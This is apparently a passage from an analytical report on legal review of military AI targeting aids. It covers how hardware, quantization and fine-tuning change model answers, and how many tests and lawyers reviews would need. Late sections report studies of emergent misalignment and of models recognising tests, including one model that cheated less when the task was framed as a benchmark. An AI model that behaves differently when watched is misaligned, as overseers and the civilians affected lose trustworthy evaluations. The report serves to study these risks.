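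These objections support the critics' conclusion much better than those about deference. A reviewer can measure how often officers follow bad advice, but has no legal basis for deciding how many lawful targets an army should attack. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany have suggested changing the law instead, for example by presuming that a strike assisted by a decision aid is unlawful if the civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Shereshevsky acknowledges that an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians. He also considers it an open question whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software.

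## How far behaviour changes with hardware, quantization and fine-tuning

A weapons reviewer can ask whether a new configuration still gives the same answers as the approved one. Researchers have measured such changes repeatedly since 2020, mostly on civilian models. In one recent test, restarting a model or switching the software that runs it changed fewer than 1 in 100 answers to fixed-choice questions, while rounding the weights to 4 bits changed about 4 to 6 in 100. The effects of fine-tuning are less predictable. Fine-tuning one model for military use barely lowered its scores on general tests, but another model, trained on risky financial data, began to give misaligned (broadly, harmful) answers about 40 per cent of the time.

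### Why the order of addition matters

As a computer works through a model's very long sums, it rounds, because it stores each number with a limited number of digits. Many AI models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent even numbers but not odd ones. The sum 256 + 1 falls exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 256. The result of adding 256, 1 and 1 therefore depends on where the computer starts:

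- (256 + 1) + 1 becomes 256 + 1, which again rounds to 256.
- 256 + (1 + 1) becomes 256 + 2, which is exactly 258.

Suppose an aid flags every vehicle whose total exceeds 257. It will flag this vehicle if the computer adds the two ones first, but not if it starts with 256. Chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format, so real differences are much smaller, but they can still determine whether a vehicle very close to the threshold is flagged.

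A chip splits a long sum into pieces, adds up the pieces in parallel and combines the results. How it splits the sum depends on the type of chip, the number of chips sharing the work, the software, and the batch size, which is the number of requests the server handles together. If all of these stay fixed, the result can be repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, includes a test in which a graphics processor (GPU) repeats one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times and gets the same result every time.

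### Small differences in long texts

A tiny numerical difference can lead a language model to write a completely different text, because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and each token depends on all the earlier ones. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an example. In one configuration, a model gave the next word "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another, "have" led by 46.65 per cent to 46.64, so the two outputs differed from that word on.

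Yuan and his co-authors tested four language models with 7 or 8 billion weights, set to always choose the most probable token, which in theory gives the same text every time. They ran each model in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, reasons at length before it answers. When it calculated in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, its texts diverged at some point between configurations on more than 90 per cent of 500 maths problems. With 32-bit numbers, they diverged on 2.2 per cent.

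Most of these divergences did not affect the final answer. On the same 500 problems, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the 12 configurations was about one percentage point. On a harder test it was 9.15 points, an often-quoted figure, but that test has only 30 problems, so the deviation is fewer than three problems at 3.33 points each. The deviation was below 2 points for the two models that answer without long reasoning. An aid that reasons for several pages before it ranks targets therefore seems more affected by such differences than one that answers at once.

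Batch size alone can produce this effect. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, again with the most probable token chosen every time. The model wrote 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, but later parts of the texts differed too. When the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

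On a shared military server, an officer could therefore get a different summary on a busy night than on a quiet one, even though nobody had changed the system. A rule requiring a new review after a material change would not apply, because the variation was already present in the system the lawyers approved. The lawyers would have to ask about it in the first review.

Engineers can remove much of the variation, but doing so can slow the model and use more memory. In a speed test on a smaller model, the lab's improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally takes 26. Calculating everything with 32-bit numbers roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with bfloat16, according to Yuan and colleagues. Their compromise stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32, which takes 34 per cent less memory than using 32 bits throughout and keeps divergence below 3.4 per cent. *Accelerating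 the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that the lab's routines still give different results on different types of GPU, and presents a method that guarantees identical results across them.

Fixed-choice questions give a clearer measure because differences in wording are hard to judge. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested two Cloudflare models, with 9 and 27 billion weights, that pick one option from a list. On 2,400 public questions, restarting the server changed 0 to 22 answers, depending on the model and its precision. Switching to different serving software changed 6 to 16 answers, and using a larger batch changed 8 to 15. None affected more than 0.92 per cent of the answers. One software package, which handled a single request at a time, reproduced every answer at 16-bit precision exactly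 after a restart.

These tests all ran on one NVIDIA machine, so they do not show how behaviour would change on a different chip. The best evidence on that comes from image classifiers.

### The same image classifier on different devices

Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran one image classifier on several kinds of hardware, including a Raspberry Pi, a desktop processor and an embedded GPU. With 32-bit numbers, every pair of devices Shin compared agreed on the label for all 1,000 test images. With 8-bit whole numbers, two devices that used the same calculation routine also agreed on all 1,000, but pairs with different routines agreed on 958 to 965, even though the stored model and its rounding scales were identical.

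Models that compute with whole numbers give less consistent results across chips, even though a computer can add whole numbers exactly in any order. The differences arise when the routine converts the exact total back to the model's usual scale and has to round it, because different routines round differently. Average accuracy did not fall, because about as many answers improved as got worse. A ministry that tests an 8-bit aid on one chip and fields it on another could therefore see about 4 per cent of its answers change with no sign of this in the accuracy score.

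Shin tested only one unit of each device, so the exact percentages may not hold for other hardware, but one failure was too large for that to matter. A Qualcomm chip ignored the rounding scales in the model file, and accuracy fell from 75 per cent to 0.5 per cent without an error message. A few test pictures would expose such a fault if someone ran them on the actual device. The chip can also affect speed. The 8-bit model ran 2.1 times faster than the 32-bit model on one processor but 1.8 times slower on another.

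A device's camera may affect a model's output more than its processor does. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) used five phones to photograph the same objects on a screen under controlled lighting, then classified the pictures with one model. Accuracy was similar across the phones, at 59 to 64 per cent, but for 14 to 17 per cent of the objects, the model was right with at least one phone's picture and wrong with another's.

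The researchers then gave five phones identical image files instead of using pictures from their own cameras. Inconsistent answers fell to 0.64 per cent, and to zero when the files were in PNG format, which loses no detail. The remaining differences apparently came from how the phones decoded compressed JPEG files. Converting raw photographs with two different programs, which stood in for the phones' image processors, made 14 per cent of the classifications inconsistent.

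The model was small and is now old, and newer ones may cope better. Even so, buying a new drone camera, or only updating the software that sharpens and compresses its pictures, could change the aid's answers more than replacing a brigade's computers would, though none of these changes alters the model itself.

### What rounding does to a weight

Quantization deliberately rounds a model's weights, which causes larger errors than changing the order of addition. A 4-bit number has 16 possible values. If these are evenly spaced from -0.8 to 0.7, they lie 0.1 apart, so a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.4. Multiplied by an input of 5, the rounded weight gives 2.00 instead of 1.85. Another weight of 0.22 becomes 0.2, and with the same input its product falls from 1.10 to 1.00. The two errors partly cancel, so the sum of the products rises only from 2.95 to 3.00.

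With billions of weights, much of the rounding error cancels out. The remaining error depends on how engineers choose the grid of allowed values. Suppose one unusually large weight in the group has a value of 7. The 16 values must then stretch from -8 to 7 in steps of 1, so weights of 0.37 and 0.22 both round to zero. Engineers avoid this by giving each small group of weights its own grid.

In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) show that 4-bit versions of the same model can behave very differently. They compressed Laya, a 421-million-weight model that picks one of several named options, and compared its answers on 1,494 artificial test items with those of the 32-bit original. A 4-bit version with a single grid of allowed values for each table of weights changed 76 per cent of the answers. Separate grids for each channel of a table cut this to 9.6 per cent, and separate grids for every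 32 weights cut it to 5.5 per cent. An engineer could truthfully call any of the three "the 4-bit version", so a legal approval that uses only those words would cover both a close copy and a nearly useless one.

Training can also help a model tolerate rounding. *TinyIceNet* (2026) describes a model that maps sea ice from satellite radar images. With 32-bit numbers it reached an F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, of 75.2 per cent. Rounding its weights to between 7 and 9 bits after training cut the score to between 13 and 44 per cent, but a version trained with 8-bit rounding already in place scored 75.2 per cent. *Quantized Edge Inference of a Self-Supervised SAR-Optical Encoder on Commodity x86 Hardware* (2026) reports that a different satellite model, which combines radar and optical images, lost nothing measurable at 8 bits. The number of bits alone is therefore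 a poor guide to how well a radar model will withstand compression.

### Why average accuracy hides changed answers

The satellite figures are averages, and an average can stay the same while many individual answers change. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 vehicles as launchers or lorries and gets 750 right. A compressed copy changes 4 per cent of the right answers and 12 per cent of the wrong ones. It loses 30 correct answers and gains 30, so both versions score 75 per cent although 60 vehicles have new labels.

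In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) measured how quantizing language models changes their answers. They counted only changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which they called "flips". Across seven standard tests and six ways of quantizing models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, accuracy changed by at most 2 per cent, but up to 13.6 per cent of answers flipped.

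Gains offset losses closely, even though most of the original answers were right, because wrong answers change more easily. They tend to have a smaller margin, which is the gap between the model's best and second-best options, and a small disturbance reverses a narrow lead more easily than a wide one. On a general-knowledge test, the largest Llama model's average margin was 0.76 when it answered correctly and 0.43 when it answered incorrectly. One 4-bit method changed 5.0 per cent of this model's correct answers and 13.2 per cent of its incorrect ones. Some of the incorrect answers changed to another wrong option, because the test offers four options. If the only options were launcher and lorry, every wrong answer that changed would become right.

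The same pattern appears in later studies of newer models. Blagojevich and Sunderland compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of models with the 16-bit originals on 2,400 questions. The 8-bit versions changed 0.88 to 2.12 per cent of the answers, and the 4-bit versions changed 3.50 to 5.79 per cent. Each version ran on the same software as its original, so a change of software could not have caused the difference.

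The clearest example comes from the larger set of 31,275 questions, where one 4-bit copy of the 27-billion-weight model differed from the original on 1,000 answers. The copy got 436 questions wrong that the original had got right, and 430 right that the original had got wrong. On the other 134, both gave wrong answers, but different ones. The copy had only six fewer correct answers overall, so both versions had an accuracy of 83.7 per cent.

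*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports an even closer balance. Rounding to 4 bits changed 6.37 per cent of the decisions of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model that served as a judge of other models' answers. Ninety-six of its decisions improved and 94 got worse, so accuracy rose by 0.07 points. The paper also offers a formula for the chance that a decision flips:

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

Here m is the original margin, σ is the typical size of the disturbance that quantization causes in that model, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance of a flip is 50 per cent when the margin is zero, 16 per cent when it equals σ, 2.3 per cent at twice σ and about 0.1 per cent at three times σ. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 89 and 100 per cent of flips had margins below twice σ. The paper tested the formula on reward models, which score other models' answers,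 and limits its conclusions to them.

If the formula also held for an aid that lists rocket launchers, it would show which vehicles to worry about. With a threshold of 0.900 and a σ of 0.01, the lorry that scores 0.898 is a fifth of σ below the threshold, so the chance that the compressed copy lists it would be about 42 per cent. For a lorry that scores 0.870, the chance would be roughly one in 700.

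Quantization changes confident answers less often, but it does change some. The most disruptive 4-bit copy of the 27-billion-weight model changed 28 (0.15 per cent) of the 19,233 answers in which the original had been at least 90 per cent confident. If an aid that scans tens of thousands of vehicles behaved similarly, it would produce several dozen such changes. An analyst who rechecked only the low-confidence answers would miss them.

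### How fine-tuning reaches beyond its subject

Fine-tuning pushes weights in a chosen direction, whereas quantization disturbs them without any aim. But each weight contributes to many answers, so fine-tuning that corrects one answer can spoil another. Suppose a simple aid scores each object by multiplying the visible share of a gun barrel by 0.5 and adding 0.2 if tyres are visible, and flags anything above 0.6. A tank covered in tyres with 40 per cent of its barrel showing scores 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the aid misses it. Engineers retrain the aid on pictures of such tanks, which raises the value for tyres from 0.2 to 0.7. The tank now scores 0.9, but a tyre-covered silage heap goes from 0.2 to 0.7, so the aid flags it too. Adding pictures of such heaps, labelled as harmless, might have made the retrained aid rely on something else.

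In 2025, Betley and colleagues described "emergent misalignment", in which narrow training, for example on insecure computer code, makes a language model misbehave on unrelated tasks. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduces the effect with Llama-3.3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights. After fine-tuning on risky financial data, the share of the model's answers that counted as misaligned rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. Adjusting the model's internal activity while it wrote reduced the share of misaligned answers to 20.8 per cent at best.

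Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the loss of alignment after fine-tuning on a narrow task varies from question to question, so a test with the wrong questions could miss most of it. They tried different training schedules for one such task and found no strong case in which the model learned it equally well and stayed better aligned in general. The original model's internal activity on a question helped to predict how well aligned its answer would be after fine-tuning. If that holds up, testers might be able to work out in advance which questions to ask again.

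These experiments used data that taught the model something harmful. Fine-tuning a model on an army's own manuals is quite different, and the one study here of fine-tuning for military tasks had a much milder result. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeRunner 20B*, trained an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites, then quantized it to 4 bits so that it could run on a laptop. They compared it with OpenAI's original on six general tests at three levels of reasoning effort. Only one of the 18 comparisons showed a statistically significant loss, on school mathematics at low effort.

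On military questions, the small model did significantly better than GPT-5, at the time one of the leading cloud models, in three of 12 comparisons and significantly worse in two. The other seven were ties, but some of those are weak evidence that the models perform equally well. On 142 questions about cyber operations, the small model's error was 39 per cent higher than GPT-5's at medium effort, but this still counted as a tie because the sample was so small.

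The developers work for the company that sells EdgeRunner. They keep the military questions secret on national security grounds, although American service members and civil servants can ask to audit them. The questions cover infantry doctrine, battlefield medicine and similar subjects, so they do not test whether a model can find a launcher. The results are averages, so changes from right to wrong answers and from wrong to right could cancel out. Still, the results are evidence that fine-tuning and 4-bit rounding do not necessarily ruin a military model.

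### Which kind of change is largest

The table shows how many answers changed in the most comparable experiments.

| Change | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Different chip, 32-bit model | Shin, 1,000 images | No labels changed |
| Different chip and routine, 8-bit model | Shin, 1,000 images | 3.5 to 4.2 per cent changed |
| Restart, new serving software or larger batch | Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2,400 questions | 0 to 0.92 per cent changed |
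| Quantization to 8 bits | Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2,400 questions | 0.88 to 2.12 per cent changed |
| Quantization to 4 bits | Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2,400 questions | 3.50 to 5.79 per cent changed |
| Fine-tuning on risky financial data | *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Llama-3.3-70B | Misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent |

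Fine-tuning can have by far the largest effect, followed by quantization to 4 bits, quantization to 8 bits, and changes of hardware or serving software. The order of the last three is fairly secure for fixed-choice questions, though Blagojevich and Sunderland could not distinguish the effect of 8-bit quantization from ordinary numerical noise in a few of their comparisons. Fine-tuning's rank is less certain because its effect depends almost entirely on the training data and is measured by the share of misaligned answers, while the other effects are measured by the share of changed answers.

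This order has two important exceptions. Hardware matters more when a model writes long texts, because one changed token can alter everything after it. It also matters more once a model has been compressed. In Shin's test, moving an 8-bit classifier to another chip changed more answers than 8-bit quantization did in Blagojevich and Sunderland's test.

Armies will often make several changes at once, as when a unit moves an aid from a data centre to a laptop. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, simulated a similar move by taking 180 text classifiers they had trained from full precision on a GPU to 8-bit numbers on an ordinary processor. Classifiers based on one design, BERT, changed about 0.3 per cent of their labels. A group based on another design, GPT-2, changed 5.6 per cent on average, and the worst model in that group changed 39 per cent. The worst case could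 not have been predicted from the average, so a good result for one aid is weak evidence about another.

The same study found that a minor software setting could have a larger effect than the numerical changes. Servers often add blanks to short texts so that all the texts processed together have the same length. In the GPT-2 classifiers, these blanks shifted the position numbers of the real words, and changing the number of blanks altered about one label in five. Numbering only the real words, both in training and in use, removed the problem, which did not occur in other designs.

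### From general benchmarks to target recognition

The arithmetic is the same whether a model is classifying a launcher or answering an exam question, so target-recognition models will flip answers for the same reasons. The percentages are much less likely to carry over, because they depend on how many cases lie close to the model's decision threshold.

Khan and Tiwari found that 4-bit rounding changed 4.3 per cent of Laya's answers on test items that resembled its training data, and 21.4 per cent on 800 questions from public tests it had not been trained for. With 16-bit rounding, the figures were 0.2 and 2.2 per cent. The comparison is extreme because Laya was close to guessing on the public questions, and a targeting aid that performed so badly should not be in service. But dust, darkness and deliberate disguise tend to lower a model's confidence in its answer, so a benchmark of clear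 pictures would understate how many answers rounding changes in battle.

Other features of general benchmarks may overstate the change in behaviour. The image set in Shin's test has 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog, and a change from one breed to another counts as a different answer. For a launcher aid, the only distinction that matters is between launchers and everything else. If the compressed copy mistakes a tanker for a timber lorry, the officer will see no difference, because neither belongs on the list.

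A classifier's scores can also change while its labels stay the same. In one case, Kasa and colleagues changed only how a bfloat16 classifier grouped its inputs, and its probability for one answer shifted by 56.7 percentage points. If an aid sorts suspected launchers by score, such a shift could reorder the list officers see, and a test that counted only changed labels would miss it.

The results on fine-tuning transfer least well. An image classifier that can only answer "launcher" or "lorry" gives no general advice that could be corrupted, so emergent misalignment, as those experiments use the term, mainly concerns aids built on language models. Image models are more likely to learn the wrong clue, as with the tyres, or to adapt too closely to one place. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues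 (2025) warn that repeated tuning for a single setting can make a weapon's model worse in environments that it was trained on but never field-tested in. Their example is a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They argue this rather than measure it, but it fits what Khan and Tiwari found on unfamiliar items.

Benchmarks also contain a very different mix of cases from a war zone. Suppose a drone films 10,000 vehicles, 10 of them launchers and the rest civilian, and the approved model wrongly lists 200 civilian vehicles as launchers. A 4-bit copy changes 1 per cent of the answers, or 100. Since there are only 10 launchers, at least 90 of those changes concern civilian vehicles. If the copy adds 50 civilian vehicles to the list and removes 40, the false-alarm rate rises only from 2.0 to 2.1 per cent. A lawyer could reasonably call that immaterial, unless most of the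 50 added vehicles were buses.

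## Whether every configuration can be tested and reviewed

Someone has to run the compressed copy and the approved model on the same footage to find out which vehicles the copy has added to the list. This is manageable for one copy, but an army that uses several kinds of machine and regularly retrains its models may produce hundreds of versions a year, and its testers and lawyers may not keep up.

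### Sixty versions of one program

In a hypothetical example, an army has a program that lists likely rocket launchers. The program runs on three types of hardware (a server in a data centre, a workstation at a brigade headquarters and a laptop). Engineers keep the model at four precisions (32, 16, 8 and 4 bits) and have fine-tuned five versions of it for different regions. That makes 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 configurations. If the engineers retrain all five versions every month, they produce 720 configurations a year.

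If a lawyer needs two working days to review each configuration, 720 reviews a year would take 1,440 days. A lawyer works about 220 days a year, so this would require six or seven full-time lawyers. A large ministry could assign that many to one program, but 40 similar programs would require about 260.

Two days per review may also be too low a guess. At two weeks each, the single program would need 33 lawyers. But most of their work would be repetition, because only the test results, which the lawyers don't produce, differ between configurations. The intended use and the rules on distinction and precautions are the same for all of them.

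The army can reduce the number of configurations. Nobody needs a 4-bit copy on a server with plenty of memory, or a 32-bit copy on a laptop that can barely hold it. If the army allowed only one precision on each type of machine, it would have 15 configurations, or 180 a year, and two lawyers could review them all with time to spare. Retraining every three months instead of every month would cut the 180 to 60. But the models would then be less effective in the field, since, as Wood and Hamilton point out, they benefit from retraining on current data from the theatre.

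Someone has to test every configuration that a unit will use, because a fault may appear only in one combination. Testing the three machines, four precisions and five fine-tuned versions separately would take 12 tests instead of 60, but could miss such a fault. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested a 4-bit copy of a 70-billion-weight Llama model whose accuracy was 18 per cent, against 57 per cent for the original. The cause was apparently a bug in the software that served the model, because the copy lost much less accuracy when the researchers spot-checked it in another program. The original model ran normally in the faulty software. Neither testing the copy in other software nor testing the faulty software with the original model would have revealed the collapse.

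### How many vehicles a test needs

Suppose testers show the program 300 ambulances and it lists none of them as a launcher. It may still list the next one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

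After 300 correct answers, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the program lists fewer than 1 in 100 ambulances. To show that it lists fewer than 1 in 1,000, they need 3,000 correct answers without a mistake. A single mistake raises the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000. The pictures must also be independent, so 3,000 frames from one film of one ambulance provide little more evidence than a single picture.

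For commoner errors, testers mainly want to know whether a new version makes more of them. Suppose the reviewed model wrongly lists 5 per cent of civilian vehicles, and the lawyers want to know if a new version lists 6 per cent. A test with 80 per cent power would detect such a rise four times out of five. If each version sees different vehicles, the number needed for each is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 0.01² ≈ 8,150

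The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent.

The number is so large partly because two sets of vehicles differ by chance. One set may simply include more muddy lorries. If both versions see the same vehicles, that problem disappears, and the only informative vehicles are those that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose these make up 3 per cent of the total, because the new version makes new mistakes on 2 per cent and corrects old ones on 1 per cent. The number needed falls to

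n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.03 / 0.01² ≈ 2,350

Among 2,350 vehicles, testers would expect about 70 disagreements, roughly two to one against the new version.

Kübler and his co-authors, who work at Amazon, recommend this kind of paired comparison, using a statistical test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. They made four changes to a smaller Llama model that should not have affected its answers: they restarted it, served it with different software, ran it on one chip instead of eight, and moved it to another type of GPU. On 25,282 questions, between 1.3 and 2.8 per cent of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, and the test correctly flagged none of the changes to the model.

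The assumed 3 per cent is therefore realistic for changes that should have no effect, but it may be too low for heavy compression or retraining. At 6 per cent, the number of vehicles needed doubles to about 4,700. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, paired tests needed a median of 2.15 times fewer cases than unpaired ones. In the hypothetical case they need 3.5 times fewer, which is plausible because a model usually agrees more with its own copy than with a different model.

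Testers need to know how many answers got worse, as well as how many changed. In one version of the smaller Llama model that calculated with 8-bit numbers, 8.7 per cent of answers flipped and accuracy did not fall. In another, 9.0 per cent flipped and accuracy fell by 0.8 points, a drop that the paired test detected. A rule based on the number of flips would have treated the two versions almost alike.

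Many published comparisons use too few cases to settle such questions. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) describes comparisons between quantized and full-precision language models as "routinely under-powered" and recommends stating in advance the smallest difference a test could detect.

Testers can save time by leaving out cases whose results are unlikely to change. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions with a little randomness added, and its result never changed on 5,604 of them. Removing those questions almost halved the test, which still caught 2,116 of the 2,472 results that changed when the model was quantized (rounded) to 4 bits. This shortcut would be sensible when engineers only quantize a model. It is riskier after fine-tuning, which may cause new mistakes on vehicles that the model always used to get right.

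### False alarms and missed changes

At a 5 per cent significance level, a test raises a false alarm in one comparison out of 20 when nothing has changed. The hypothetical army makes 720 comparisons a year, so it would get about 36 false alarms, half of them apparent improvements. Testers could repeat the flagged comparisons on fresh footage, which would leave about two false alarms. But two tests in a row would detect a real one-point rise in errors only 64 per cent of the time. The army could instead demand much stronger evidence before it raises an alarm, but it would need about 7,000 vehicles for each comparison to keep the chance of any false alarm during the year to 5 per cent.

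A more serious weakness of this approach is that a new version passes unless testers find a significant difference. Almost any version will therefore pass a very small test, and an engineer who is short of time has a reason to choose one. With 200 vehicles, testers would expect only six disagreements between the old and new versions. Even if these were split three to three, the new version could still be two percentage points worse.

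The army can avoid this by reversing the burden of proof, as the developers of the lung-disease software did. A new version would pass only if the 95 per cent confidence interval excluded a rise in errors of one point or more, so a small test would make passing harder. The drawback is that with 2,350 vehicles, about one in five versions as accurate as the old one would fail, or roughly 145 a year. With 5,000 vehicles, the number falls to about 12 a year.

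Testing an image classifier on 5,000 vehicles is not much of a burden. Over the year, the 720 configurations would have to classify 3.6 million pictures, which would take 100 hours of computing at ten pictures a second. People have to label the 5,000 vehicles only once, because the same labels can be used for every version.

A language model that writes summaries is much harder to test because no fixed label shows whether a summary has left out something important. Having people judge 3.6 million summaries at one minute each would take 60,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 34 people. Testers would have to rely mostly on questions with a definite answer, such as which of 12 sites is nearest to a school, and read only a sample of the summaries. A second model could grade the rest, but its grades can also change after an update, so it would need testing too.

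### One full review and many automatic tests

Whether the army can cope depends on the difference between testing a configuration and reviewing it. Testing all 720 versions takes mainly computer time, while a full legal review of each takes 1,440 days of lawyers' time. The army could therefore divide the work as follows:

1. Lawyers carry out a full review of one reference configuration, for example the 16-bit model on the server. They consider its intended use, the staff who will check its output and the conditions in which it will work. Testers agree with them on the test vehicles and the limits.
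2. Every other configuration goes through a regression test on the type of machine that the unit will use. If it stays within the limits, the original approval covers it.
3. A configuration goes back to the lawyers if it crosses a limit. It also goes back if its use changes, for example because it now looks for people or because fewer analysts check the list, even if its test results are excellent.

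This resembles approving listed changes in advance, but it applies to everything a unit might run. Suppose the reference review takes 20 days and 40 versions come back each year, including about 12 that fail by chance. If each of these versions takes two days, the total is 100 days.

| Arrangement (hypothetical) | What lawyers review each year | Legal days | Full-time lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review of every configuration | 720 versions | 1,440 | 6.5 |
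| One precision for each type of machine | 180 versions | 360 | 1.6 |
| Full review of a reference, tests for the rest | The reference and 40 returned versions | 100 | 0.5 |

Even if each of the five fine-tuned versions needed its own reference review, the total would be only 180 days.

Lawyers would never see about 680 of the versions, but this seems compatible with Article 36 if those versions have the same function and nearly the same performance as the reference, since they are then hardly "new". The test used to establish this may have measured the wrong things. To guard against that, the lawyers could choose ten versions that passed at random each year and look at the individual mistakes as well as the totals.

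The reference also becomes outdated. After a year, it may not recognise the enemy's newer vehicles, and a retrained version could easily outperform it on the old footage while making new mistakes elsewhere. When testers add new footage, they have to run the reference on it as well, so the army must keep a working copy. At some point the lawyers should review a newer version and make that the reference.

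### Who sets the limit

Commanders must do everything feasible to verify their targets, but neither the Protocol nor any other legal rule sets what share of a target list may be wrong. Someone has to choose the one-point limit in this example, and the choice involves more than law or statistics.

Testers know how small a difference they can measure, and lawyers know that misidentifying an ambulance is legally more serious than misidentifying a parked lorry. But neither group normally has the authority to accept a risk to civilians on the state's behalf. A senior official who answers for the program should take advice from both groups and set the limit in writing before engineers build the next version. Australia already has Accountable Officers who could set it. In the United States, the lawyers can only advise, so another official would have to set it. The commander who wants the update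 and the company that sells it should not set the limit.

The official could start from how much checking the staff can do. Suppose the program scans 10,000 civilian vehicles a day and wrongly lists 5 per cent of them, or 500, while the analysts have time to check 600 entries properly. A rise to 6 per cent would fill their time, and any further rise would force them to hurry or skip entries, which is a good reason to limit the increase to one percentage point. The official still has to decide openly how many wrong entries the analysts may miss before the program becomes unacceptable.

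A single overall limit will rarely be enough. If the error rate is allowed to rise by one percentage point, a system could make 50 more mistakes on 5,000 vehicles, and all of them could be on ambulances. Protected vehicles therefore need separate limits, and the 3/n rule can be used to estimate roughly how many pictures those limits would require.

### Footage from another place

All these calculations are valid only if the test vehicles resemble those the program will be used on. Tests on five thousand vehicles filmed on a training ground in summer may reveal very little about how the program will perform in a besieged town in winter. Assaad and Dorsey also doubt that simulations can fully reproduce the changing conditions of a battle.

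A good overall result can hide a serious failure in one set of conditions. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 test vehicles are in heavy dust, and a new version's error rate in dust rises from 5 to 25 per cent. That adds 20 mistakes, or 0.4 per cent of the whole test, so the version passes. In a desert campaign, it would wrongly list a quarter of the civilian vehicles in heavy dust. Testers could set a separate limit for each of ten conditions, but would then need about 50,000 labelled vehicles.

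Recent footage from the theatre would be better, if someone had time to label it. Comparing the new version with the reference on the same footage greatly reduces the labelling. When the only possible answers are "launcher" and "not a launcher", exactly one version is wrong whenever the two disagree. Testers can run both on 5,000 unlabelled vehicles and have analysts examine only the disagreements, perhaps 150. This shows whether the new version is worse than the reference, but it does not reveal mistakes that both make, so it cannot show whether either is good enough for the new theatre. Analysts may also be unable to identify some vehicles from drone footage alone.

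### When a model recognises a test

Unlike an image classifier, a large language model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it does in real work. The UK's AI Security Institute, which examines new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make these systems possible to monitor are weakening, so it may become harder to notice when a model behaves worse in use than it did in tests.

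Models can often tell tests from real use when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations or coding sessions and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

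Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does, and the evidence is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when an added line described the task as part of a benchmark. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the result tentative.

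*SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the hazardous tasks in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39 per cent of the others. But the study found no systematic influence of such mentions on outcomes. In one case, a model wrote in its reasoning that the scene was probably a simulated test and that refusing might be the right answer, then carried out the unsafe instruction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also cites research in which models that mentioned a test behaved much as usual, but it still calls the problem of models recognising tests "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument".

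For the hypothetical army, the worst case would be a new version that detects tests better than the reference does. It might rank targets carefully during the regression test and less carefully at headquarters, so the comparison would overrate it. Testers could reduce this risk by using real requests from the headquarters' records, with the original wording and spelling mistakes, instead of questions written for the test. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. An army could try this only if it had the model's weights.

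### What the supplier knows and can change

Often only the supplier has the model's weights, and it may also hold most of the performance data. Goussac and Liivoja, whose work on the role of industry appears in the Lieber Institute series, advise states to plan how they will obtain and use such data for legal reviews.

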